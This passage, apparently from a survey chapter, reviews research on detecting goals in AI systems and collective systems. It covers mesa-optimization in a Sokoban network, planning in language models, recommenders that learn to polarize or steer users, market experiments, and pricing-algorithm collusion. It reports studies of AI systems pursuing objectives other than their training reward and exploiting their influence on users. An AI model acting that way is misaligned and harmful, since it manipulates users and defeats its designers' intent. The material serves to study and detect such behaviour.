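Getting the right answer does not show which method a network used. An exact calculation of the best line would also give 6 in this example. But if the prompt contained the pair (1, 2) twice, one step of gradient descent with the same η would give 2.4, while the exact method would still give 6. Shuffling the examples is another test. The gradient descent step adds up a term for each example, so their order makes no difference, and a network whose answer changes after shuffling is not doing exactly this step.

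Later researchers questioned how much such results reveal about goals. Jenner and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that such work used simple tasks and networks trained specifically for the studies. Taufeeque and colleagues objected in 2025 that fitting a line to examples is not the behavior of an agent. It is optimization, but it does not involve preferring one state of the outside world to another.

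### Can a classifier recognize a goal?

All of these studies required a detailed understanding of one network. Xu and Rivera tried in 2024 to find a shortcut, a classifier that could recognize goal-directedness in general. They started from the idea that a goal-directed policy is more likely to come from optimizing a reward than from choosing a policy at random, and defined goal-directedness as the ratio of the two probabilities:

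G = P(policy | optimized for a reward) / P(policy | chosen at random)

If both sources are equally common and a classifier gives a probability *p* that the policy came from optimization, then G = p/(1 − p) by Bayes' rule. A policy with p = 0.8 would score 4. They also used a version that compares *sparse* rewards, which the system gets in only a few situations, with *dense* ones, which it can get almost anywhere. They reasoned that a system has to look further ahead to earn a sparse reward.

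The researchers first tested the idea on small artificial environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place, since optimized policies tended to keep more options open. They then trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every *token* (a word or part of a word), and others from only one randomly chosen token in each text. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies that had learned from ten tokens between the other two groups.

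The classifier may be detecting how the researchers trained a model rather than whether the model has a goal. Learning from one token instead of all of them could leave many traces, such as smaller changes to the weights. All the models were learning to predict text, and the experiment does not show that those that learned from fewer tokens looked further ahead. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed. A better test would use models that had the same kind of training but differed on an independent measure of planning, such as the effect of editing a plan.

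### Planned rhymes and written reasoning

The best-known evidence of planning inside a large language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented words that could end that line. When the researchers suppressed or replaced the representation of one of these words, the model wrote a different line that led to a different ending.

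The model had therefore chosen words in the middle of the line partly because of how the line would end. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats this as evidence against the view that a system trained to predict the next token can look only one token ahead, but notes that the planning is limited and covers only one line. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the method explains what a model does with a particular prompt, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to any level. The rhyming study also gives no sign of a hidden objective, because couplets are supposed to rhyme.

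Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another place to look for plans. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used this reasoning to reconstruct which moves language models considered when playing four-in-a-row. The models looked less far ahead than people did. How far ahead the models looked did not help explain how well they played, once the researchers accounted for how many alternatives the models considered. In people, however, expertise depended mainly on looking further ahead.

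This is evidence about what the models wrote. A model may work something out without writing it down, or write down a line of play that has no effect on its move. The chess study by Sandmann and colleagues is a reason to take these possibilities seriously, and they point to similar cases in language models. For example, when a prompt contains false examples, a model's middle layers may contain the right answer, which its later layers then replace.

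### Planning, optimizing and having another objective

Reports about neural networks often conflate having a plan, optimizing, and optimizing for an unintended goal, although evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A traveller with a printed itinerary has a plan but may never have compared it with any other. A travel agent who compares a hundred routes and picks the cheapest is optimizing. An agent who secretly picks the route with the highest commission is optimizing for something other than what the customer asked for.

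The evidence is strongest for planning. The Sokoban network acts on a stored plan, Leela looks ahead in difficult positions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares its rhymes in advance. Nobody designed these networks to demonstrate planning, but two were set up or trained in ways that encouraged it. For the Sokoban network, Guez and colleagues chose a game that rewards planning and a network that could repeat its calculations. Leela learned to imitate the results of a search program, so its training favored look-ahead unusually strongly.

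The evidence for optimization is good but less complete. The Sokoban network generates alternatives, rejects some and selects among the rest, and it learned to do so from reward alone. This fits the broad idea of an optimizer. The stricter definition of Hubinger and colleagues requires an explicitly represented objective. The network meets it only if activity that increases in response to targets and decreases in response to walls counts as such an objective. In Leela, Cruz found signs of several lines of play, but researchers have not yet fully described how the network compares them.

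The claim that a network optimizes for an objective other than its training reward rests mainly on one experiment from the 2025 Sokoban study. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They planted both routes in the network's activity, leaving each two squares short of completion, and the network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. During training, every step had reduced the network's reward by 0.1 points, so a network maximizing that reward would have chosen the shorter route both times. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that its objective differs, harmlessly, from its training reward.

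The experiment shows that the network does not compare the lengths of routes directly. It is weaker evidence that the network has an objective other than finding short routes. Without planted routes, the shorter route usually connects first, so taking the first one that connects is a quick way to find a short one. Similarly, a traveller who takes the first train to the right city may want to arrive as early as possible, even if a later train would sometimes get there sooner.

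The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level are a clearer case of competently pursuing the wrong outcome. But that experiment tested their behavior and did not show that they were searching for ways to reach the end. To demonstrate everything Hubinger and colleagues worried about, researchers would have to find a network that pursues an outcome its training did not reward, and show that editing its internal evaluation of plans changes which outcome it pursues.

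## Simulations and audits of recommender systems

A recommender trained to get clicks can get more of them by predicting better what each user already likes, or by changing users so that they click more often or become easier to predict. Training it for clicks allows both, so the hypothesis is that a recommender could learn to change its users without having a hidden objective and without anyone intending it.

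A recommender steers its users if it shows them items because of how those items will change what they do later. An observer who suspected steering would look for users whose tastes drift toward whatever earns the platform more clicks, but this drift can have other causes. A recommender that ranks items only by how likely people are to engage with them now may still change people as a side effect, because what they see affects them. Users and creators may also be adapting by themselves, as when users follow new accounts and creators make more of whatever gets attention. Some users may resist the recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences.

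Any recommender that reliably gets clicks is an optimizer in the broad sense. The dispute is over whether it gets those clicks partly by changing its users.

### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners whose behavior changes the data they receive later. Such changes can be harmless or even useful, as when drivers heed a collision alarm and avoid crashes that would otherwise have appeared in its data. But developers often want a learner to ignore its influence on future data, so they usually reward it only for immediate results.

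To find out whether this works, Krueger and colleagues built a very simple test. In each round, the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward is

R = C_last − ½ · C_now − ½

where *C* is 1 if it cooperated in that round and 0 if it defected. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. But training credits each choice only with the reward from the same round, so the learner should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is exploiting its influence on the future, and it fails the test.

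Learners with ordinary training passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated. Their own training still did not count later rewards, but learners that had been cooperating had already collected the benefits by the time the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

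Some learners cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. The same correlation can lead a learner with no outer loop to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although the researchers had to choose starting conditions that made this possible. Rewarding only immediate results therefore does not guarantee that a learner will ignore the future.

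The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but another learner gets the benefit. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20 percent in small populations with replacement after every round.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. They assumed that users come back more often if they like what they see at the top of the page, and that putting an article there always makes the user more interested in its topic. The second assumption guarantees that every recommender changes its users' interests. With an outer loop that selected for accurate predictions of clicks, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed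 faster and further. The outer loop also produced larger changes than ordinary training at the same accuracy, but only when accuracy was above 60 percent.

The changes under ordinary training are a side effect, but the extra change suggests that the outer loop selected recommenders partly for their influence on users. Context swapping did not solve the problem here. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site diverge, so a recommender that suits one copy's users does not suit another's.

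A company also runs an outer loop when it tests several versions of its recommender on real users and keeps the one that brings the most users back. Its engineers could truthfully say that the recommender only predicts clicks, even if their choice of versions favored those that changed users. In that case, the recommender and the selection process would together be steering users.

### Learning to polarize

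Other simulations reward the recommender for long-term engagement from the start. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define tampering by comparing the policy the recommender learned with the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the recommender is exploiting its influence on users. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

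In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side push people further toward their own side. Each right-wing article therefore multiplies a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75 percent.

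Suppose that showing this user a right-wing article multiplies the chance of a click on each later left-wing article by 1.1, from 0.40 to 0.44. Showing it instead of a left-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks now, but the later gains exceed this loss if at least eight recommendations remain. We should therefore expect a recommender that polarizes people to do it early.

The recommender, trained by Q-learning on five types of users, learned to do this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked and the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles. It then switched to left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whose preferences it could not change, what they already liked. The recommender learned the same strategy each time the researchers retrained it, and also used it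 on types of users that were not in the training.

A much simpler recommender got about as many clicks. It chose at random for the first ten recommendations, then stuck with the source that had done best. An auditor who looked only at total clicks could therefore miss the tampering, which is visible in the order of the recommendations. The experiment is good evidence that a standard algorithm can learn to steer people when steering is possible and rewarded, but it doesn't show that real people react to opposing views as these simulated users do.

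### Estimating how far users would move

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating a recommender's influence before deploying it. They represent a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u_t* and an item as another list *x_t*. They model the user's engagement with the item as the dot product *x_t · u_t*, which is larger when the two lists match better.

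To measure a shift, they needed to know how preferences would have developed without the recommender. As a baseline, they used a recommender that picks items at random, and they called the resulting preferences "natural". The size of the shift is then

Shift = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^natural ]

A large value means that users engage with items they would not have cared for if they had seen random recommendations instead.

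Carroll and colleagues simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, which created an incentive for a recommender to move people toward those preferences. The study compared a recommender that maximizes immediate engagement, one that maximizes long-term engagement, and one that also gets credit for items that suit users' initial and natural preferences.

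| | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with credit for other preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same items, judged by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Same items, judged by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Shift (first row minus third) | 3.70 | 8.58 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement. It recommended items that its users would have slightly disliked if their tastes had developed under random recommendations instead. But the recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement also shifted users' tastes, nearly half as much. A change in users' tastes is therefore not enough to show that a recommender was steering them.

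Preferences can't be observed directly on a real platform, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from records of what users saw and chose, and to predict how they would change under a new recommender. The network ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated the long-term recommender's shift at about 3.5 when the actual shift was 8.6. A platform that relied on such an estimate might identify the worse recommender but badly underestimate the harm. The method also requires an assumption about how people choose between items. In addition, random recommendations are not neutral if most of the available content is of one kind.

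The simulations make different assumptions about how people change. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, a left-wing user who sees a right-wing article becomes more interested in right-wing articles, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's, the user becomes more attached to left-wing ones. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the effect depends on what the user then expects to see. A strategy that polarizes people under one set of assumptions could make them more moderate under another, so only evidence from real users can show how a deployed recommender influences them.

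### Effects of real feeds

Companies use reinforcement learning in recommenders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one such recommender at YouTube, which changed watch time by less than one percent in live tests. The published plot covers five days, which is too short to reveal a slow change in what people like.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users. One was ranked by Twitter using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet. The other showed the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users answered questions about the first ten tweets from each feed, mixed in random order.

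Tweets from the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24), and they made readers feel worse about that side. Users rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher overall but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that this ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so it seems to fit users' behavior better than their stated preferences.

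The audit shows that the ranking affects what people see and how they feel right afterward. Twitter designed the ranking to predict engagement, so its objective was already known. The effects could be side effects of that objective, and the audit does not show whether the algorithm also chose tweets for their influence on later behavior. Milli and colleagues looked at each user's feeds at one point in time, so they could not observe changes in users. They also note that the chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm influences whom people follow and what creators post.

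In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either its algorithmic or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. It did not significantly change which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on opinions.

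People who switched to the algorithm also followed more conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Turning the algorithm off does not unfollow these accounts, which may explain why it had so little effect. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

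This experiment shows a lasting effect on users, but it does not show why the algorithm favored conservative posts. Those posts may have been more engaging, or the company may have preferred them. The experiment also does not show that users had become more inclined to click, because engagement rose while they were using a more engaging feed. To tell whether the people had also changed, researchers would have to give both groups the same feed afterward.

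If a platform kept people engaged by polarizing them, feeds that made them less polarized should reduce the time they spend there. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people in the United States for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A shorter experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), found a similar effect of about two points.

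In Stray and colleagues' experiment, alternative rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Polarizing people therefore does not seem necessary to keep them on X, but a recommender could still have learned to do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender did, even though a simpler method worked about as well. The experiment identifies the effects of the alternative rankings, not whether the platforms' own rankings have an objective. The experiment's extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what creators had an incentive to post.

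### When a sleep reminder keeps people awake

A case from a short-video platform looks much more like an optimizer resisting interference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged users to go to bed. The platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

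Luo and colleagues explain this without appealing to steering. The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to estimate how much they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more of it. The campaign itself increased use, so the recommender was not restoring a level of use that the campaign had lowered.

Random assignment identifies the campaign's effect on use, and the later changes in recommendations suggest that the recommender learned from it. It is harder to tell whether the campaign revealed a taste for celebrity videos or created one, because both would lead to more clicks and the recommender would respond to those clicks in the same way. In either case, a recommender that only predicts engagement could produce the whole pattern.

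### An experiment that could detect steering

To detect steering, an experimenter has to change how recommendations affect later data while keeping immediate clicks the same. A platform could start with pairs of videos that users are equally likely to click on tonight. In each pair, earlier randomized trials have shown that one video, the "hook", makes people click more a month later. A recommender that predicts only tonight's clicks should not favor hooks.

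If the recommender does favor hooks, a search for the best-fitting utility function, as in MEG, might detect the pattern but would not explain it. The recommender might favor long videos, for example, and hooks might be longer. The platform would therefore train a second copy of the recommender on altered records. It would leave tonight's clicks unchanged but shuffle users' later behavior between people who saw the hook and similar people who saw the other video, so that hooks no longer predicted extra later clicks. If the second copy stopped favoring hooks, the original must have favored them because they increased later clicks.

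The company also has to replace the real records with the shuffled ones wherever it compares versions of the recommender. Otherwise the outer loop could bring back the preference for hooks, as it brought back cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' test.

A separate comparison of engagement ranking with random order would show how much of the drift in users' tastes depends on the ranking.

| Change | If the recommender steers | If drift is a side effect of ranking | If users and creators adapt by themselves |
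|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle later behavior, keep tonight's clicks | It stops favoring hooks | It never favored hooks | It never favored hooks |
| Replace engagement ranking with random order | Drift shrinks | Drift shrinks | Drift continues |

More than one process may be at work, in which case the drift would shrink without disappearing.

The groups also have to be separate, but they usually aren't when platforms compare algorithms. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains that both algorithms normally learn from the same pool of data, so each one's effect on its users influences what the other recommends. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found signs of this problem in a system with millions of users. One solution is to let each algorithm learn only from its own users. A stricter design also divides the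 content, so that users in one group never see items assigned to the other. This would also help separate the creators' responses if the platform assigned whole creators to groups rather than single videos. But each algorithm would have less data and fewer items to recommend, and full separation is often impractical.

Outside researchers can do parts of this work. They can reorder what people see with a browser extension, or pay participants to switch feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues did, though they had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they used. Only the platform can retrain the recommender on altered records or control how the company chooses between versions. It would be experimenting on people's preferences, so it would need their consent and should choose harmless changes, such as a growing interest in gardening videos. An outside auditor could set the pairs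 of videos and the predictions in advance, then check the results against the platform's records.

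## Testing markets and pricing algorithms for a common goal

A recommender's owner decides what to train it for, but nobody sets an objective for a whole market. The market's results can still look planned. One way to find out what produces them is to remove the traders' skill and see which results remain.

### Traders who bid at random

In the late 1980s, Shyam Sunder taught a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote programs to trade against one another. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that the students asked him for a program to compete against. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer offered a random price between zero and what the item was worth to it. When six buyers and six sellers all ran this program, prices came close to the $82–86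 that economic theory predicted. The programs together made about 99 percent of the possible gains, as the students had when they traded by hand. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared these programs with business students and with programs that could also make losses. Twelve traders took part in each of five markets, which differed in supply and demand. Each trader knew only their own costs or values. They traded by *double auction*, in which buyers call out rising bids while sellers call out falling offers, and a sale takes place when the two meet. The measure of success was

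efficiency = actual gains from trade / largest possible gains from trade

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that the students and the programs that avoided losses both reached about 99 percent. The unrestricted programs reached 90 percent at most, and their prices did not settle.

Avoiding losses is not enough to produce such a result, as Tubaro (2009) shows in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* with a small example. Buyers want five units, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to them, and sellers have five units that cost 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The largest possible gain comes from trading only the three most valued units and the three cheapest:

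(10 + 8 + 6) − (1 + 3 + 5) = 15

But if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody makes a loss and the total gain is only 5.

The auction makes the better matches more likely because only the highest bid and the lowest offer count. If each buyer bids at random between zero and the unit's value to them, the buyer who values it at 10 bids 5 or more half the time. The buyer who values it at 8 does so 38 percent of the time, the buyer who values it at 6 does so 17 percent of the time, and the other two never do. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs therefore tend to trade first. As they leave, the range of possible prices narrows, and the last trades take place near the predicted price. Several rounds of bidding also give traders who could profit from each other more chances to meet.

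High efficiency is therefore poor evidence that traders are clever or even trying hard. Measured against random bids under the same rules, the students' 99 percent efficiency shows almost no optimization power of their own. The market is still an optimizer in the broad sense, since it reliably produces large gains from trade, but much of the optimization comes from the auction rules.

Researchers disagree about how much of the market's efficiency comes from its rules. Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget limit that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no real market could impose it. A buyer with $100 can bid $80 for something worth only $60 to her, because the organizers have no way of knowing what it is worth to her. They conclude that the ban is a feature of the traders, who accept only trades that leave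 them no worse off. Tubaro likewise argues that these traders have more than zero intelligence. This criticism seems right, so the auction does need some sense of self-interest from its traders, but far less than economists had assumed.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the prices converge. In their comparison, the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs with a simple method of learning from past bids. Random traders' prices narrow during each period, then scatter again when the next one begins. An observer who wants to know whether traders are learning should therefore look at the spread of prices rather than efficiency. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price of random traders can differ from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric.

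An abstract for ZIMI2 (2021), a conference on traders of zero or minimal intelligence, describes a test on a large set of trades made by people in classrooms. A model of random bidding explained the prices better than a model of learning did, but the learning model explained the efficiency better. The best account combined 70 percent learners with 30 percent traders who sometimes made bids that would lose them money.

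Strategy can also make results worse than chance. In *Strategies used as spectroscopy of financial markets reveal new stylized facts* (2011), Zhou, Mu and colleagues took a year of orders for 43 stocks on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange and moved each investor's trades to random times, keeping their number and size the same. They did this 2,000 times for each investor. On average, random timing earned more than the real timing, for both individuals and institutions. The investors' results differed from the random ones, so they were evidently following strategies, but an observer who looked only for success would have missed this. Zhou and colleagues add that random timing might not do so well if most investors used it.

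### A crowd without a controller

Whether a group does better than chance can depend on a detail unrelated to what its members want. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo studied the *minority game*, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997. In each round, an odd number of players choose between two groups, and everyone in the smaller group gets a point. Commuters choosing between two roads face a similar problem.

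Each player starts with two randomly chosen strategies. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible record of which group won the last *m* rounds. With a memory of three rounds, the table has eight rows. In each round, players use whichever of their two strategies would have scored better so far.

With 101 players, the group does best when 50 win. If everyone tossed a coin, the number on each side would vary with a standard deviation of about 5, and on average 46 or 47 players would win. Savit and colleagues found that players with short memories did much worse than coin-tossers. Players with a memory of six rounds did better than coin-tossers, but as memory grew beyond that, results slowly approached the coin-toss level.

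When memories are short, players are more likely to choose the same group at once. Suppose group 1 wins after a certain record of past results. Every strategy that chose group 1 gains a point, and the next time the same record comes up, any player with such a strategy will tend to use it. About a quarter of the players have two strategies that both choose group 0, so they stay out. The other 76 or so join group 1 and lose. With longer memories, there are more possible records and more ways for strategies to differ, so players are less likely to choose the same group.

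In every version of the game, each player wants points for themselves. A group can therefore coordinate better than chance without having a common goal, or worse than chance even when all its players are intelligent.

The game also shows that an analyst who doesn't look back far enough in market records could mistake a pattern for randomness. When the players remembered four rounds, their competition removed any information about the next winner from the last four results, but the last five results still helped predict it.

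### Whether purchases fit one utility function

If a market has a goal of its own, its purchases should fit a single utility function. Economists test for this with *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost less, they reveal a preference for the first. If they later buy the second basket when the first would have cost less, the two choices contradict each other, and no fixed utility function under which more is better can explain both. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits such a function exactly when it contains no contradictions of this kind, either between two purchases or in a longer cycle, such as revealed preferences for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

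The utility function has to depend only on the goods and stay the same when prices change, which rules out a function that awards a system one point for whatever it does. But if the shopper's budgets never cross, as when prices stay fixed while income rises, any purchases that use up the budget will pass the test.

Consistent people can still form an inconsistent whole. In the table, tea first costs 1 and coffee 2, then the prices swap.

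| Prices of tea and coffee | Ann buys | Bob buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 tea, 2 coffee | 0 tea, 3 coffee | 0 tea, 5 coffee |
| 2 and 1 | 3 tea, 1 coffee | 1 tea, 0.5 coffee | 4 tea, 1.5 coffee |

Ann spends 4 at first, when her later basket would have cost 5, so she could not have bought it. Bob spends 2.5 later, when his earlier basket would have cost 3. Each shopper's choices are consistent. But together they spend 10 at first, when their later combined basket would have cost 7, and 9.5 later, when their earlier one would have cost 5. An observer who saw only the totals would conclude that no single shopper with fixed tastes could have made these purchases.

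The totals can contradict each other even when incomes don't change. An observer might otherwise blame the shift in money from Bob, whose budget fell from 6 to 2.5, to Ann, whose budget rose from 4 to 7. If each always has 6 to spend, Ann might buy three coffees first and spend the rest on tea, while Bob buys three teas first and spends the rest on coffee. Together they buy 3 teas and 4.5 coffees at the first prices, and 4.5 teas and 3 coffees at the second. Each total costs 12 when they buy it and would have cost 10.5 at the other prices, so the totals again contradict each other. This happens because when the drink that one of them buys first gets cheaper, that person spends the savings on the other drink.

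Passing the test is weak evidence of a single goal. Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that researchers compare the result with what random purchases would produce. With the total budgets from the table, a shopper who chose at random along each budget line would fail the test only about 11 percent of the time. An observer needs choices from many crossing budgets before a pass is good evidence of a single goal.

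In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little the consistency of individuals implies about the whole. Their result concerns *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount they bring to sell. Write *z(p)* for the list of excess demands at prices *p*. It must respond smoothly enough to prices to have no jumps, it must depend only on relative prices, and because people pay for what they buy with what they sell, it must satisfy

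p · z(p) = 0

As long as no price gets too close to zero, any rule that meets these conditions could come from a market of ordinary utility maximizers, with no more people than goods. For example, total demand for a good could rise, then fall, then rise again as its price increases.

The theorem shows that such markets are possible, not that they are common. Werner Hildenbrand argued in *Market Demand* (1994) that if people's spending patterns differ enough, total demand becomes more regular than any one person's. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that an observer who also knows each person's income can sometimes rule out utility maximization. Still, the theorem shows that consistent members don't guarantee a consistent group, and the random traders show that the reverse inference also fails. Tubaro, drawing on Sunder, combines these two points and concludes that individual rationality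 seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly behavior in the group.

### When a market maximizes something

Under some conditions a market does maximize a single quantity. Takashi Negishi proved this in 1960 for markets in which everyone takes prices as given, people can trade everything they care about, and extra consumption is worth less and less to each person. The outcome is then the one that maximizes

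W = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

given the goods available. Here *u* is each person's utility, and the weight λ is 1 divided by the utility that person would get from one more euro. The rich usually have large weights, because one more euro means little to them.

An observer could therefore call *W* the market's goal, but its weights come from the same prices and incomes that the goal is supposed to explain. If Ann becomes richer and Bob poorer, her weight will usually rise and his fall, and the market will maximize a different sum. To predict the outcome of a large change, the observer would need the new weights, which depend on that outcome.

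The weights stay fixed in special cases. If an extra euro is worth the same to everyone, however rich they are, all the weights are equal and the market maximizes total gains from trade. Gode and Sunder's markets were like this, so the researchers could measure success with one number. Edmund Eisenberg found another case in 1961. If people's shares of total income never change, and each person buys goods in the same proportions whatever their budget, total purchases fit one utility function. Ann breaks the second condition because she buys three coffees before anything else.

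Economists often ignore these conditions and model a whole economy as one "representative" person. Alan Kirman criticized the practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). Even if the representative person's choices match the economy's current totals, they may respond to a new tax differently from the real people. The representative person may even prefer one policy when every real person prefers another. If people with simple behavior interact in complicated ways, a single person whose choices reproduced the result would need very strange tastes.

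A fitted goal can therefore summarize past behavior but be a poor basis for prediction and a worse one for advice. This also applies to *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (Halperin and Feldshteyn, 2018), which models the stock market as one agent of limited rationality that represents the sum of all investors, not an average one. Halperin and Feldshteyn assume that this agent keeps rebalancing toward the best portfolio. They infer its reward from market data and estimate how rational it is with a number β, much like the β in MEG. This might be a useful way to monitor a market, but the model assumes an agent from the start, so a good fit alone would not be evidence of a goal.

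The AI researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that lacking a single utility function does not necessarily make a system exploitable. Suppose Ann and Bob make decisions together and each has a veto.

| Plan | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 5 | 3 |
| Mountains, worse hotel | 4 | 2 |
| Seaside | 2 | 6 |

Ann vetoes any switch from the mountains to the seaside, and Bob vetoes any switch from the seaside to the mountains, whether the mountain hotel is the better or the worse one. If refusing to switch in either direction meant that two plans were equally good, both mountain plans would be as good as the seaside, and so as good as each other. But the pair will always switch from the worse hotel to the better one, so no single utility function fits their choices. Still, no series of switches can leave them with a worse version of the plan they started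 with, because both must agree to each switch.

Wentworth argued that traders in a market refuse exchanges that would leave them worse off, and that the distribution of wealth acts as a memory, so what the market does next depends on its history. Checking whether anyone can exploit a market would therefore be the wrong test for finding its goal.

Wentworth and David Lorell later raised a difficulty in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). If Ann and Bob expect many such decisions, both can gain by agreeing beforehand to give way on some in return for getting more from others. Enough of these agreements would remove the deadlocks and make the pair act more like one agent. Real markets offer some contracts of this kind, such as insurance, but far from all. The contracts people can sign may therefore partly determine how close a market comes to having one utility function.

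### Forcing a pricing program to cheat

An obvious candidate for a common goal among a small group of sellers is their combined profit. High prices alone do not show that the sellers are pursuing it. Economists usually reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. An investigator can test whether sellers would punish a cut by making one of them lower its price and watching how the others respond.

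Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two firms whose products were similar but not identical. Each firm's program chose from 15 prices, knew only the two prices from the previous round, and learned by Q-learning. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, which made 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price *a* in situation *s*, it updated one entry:

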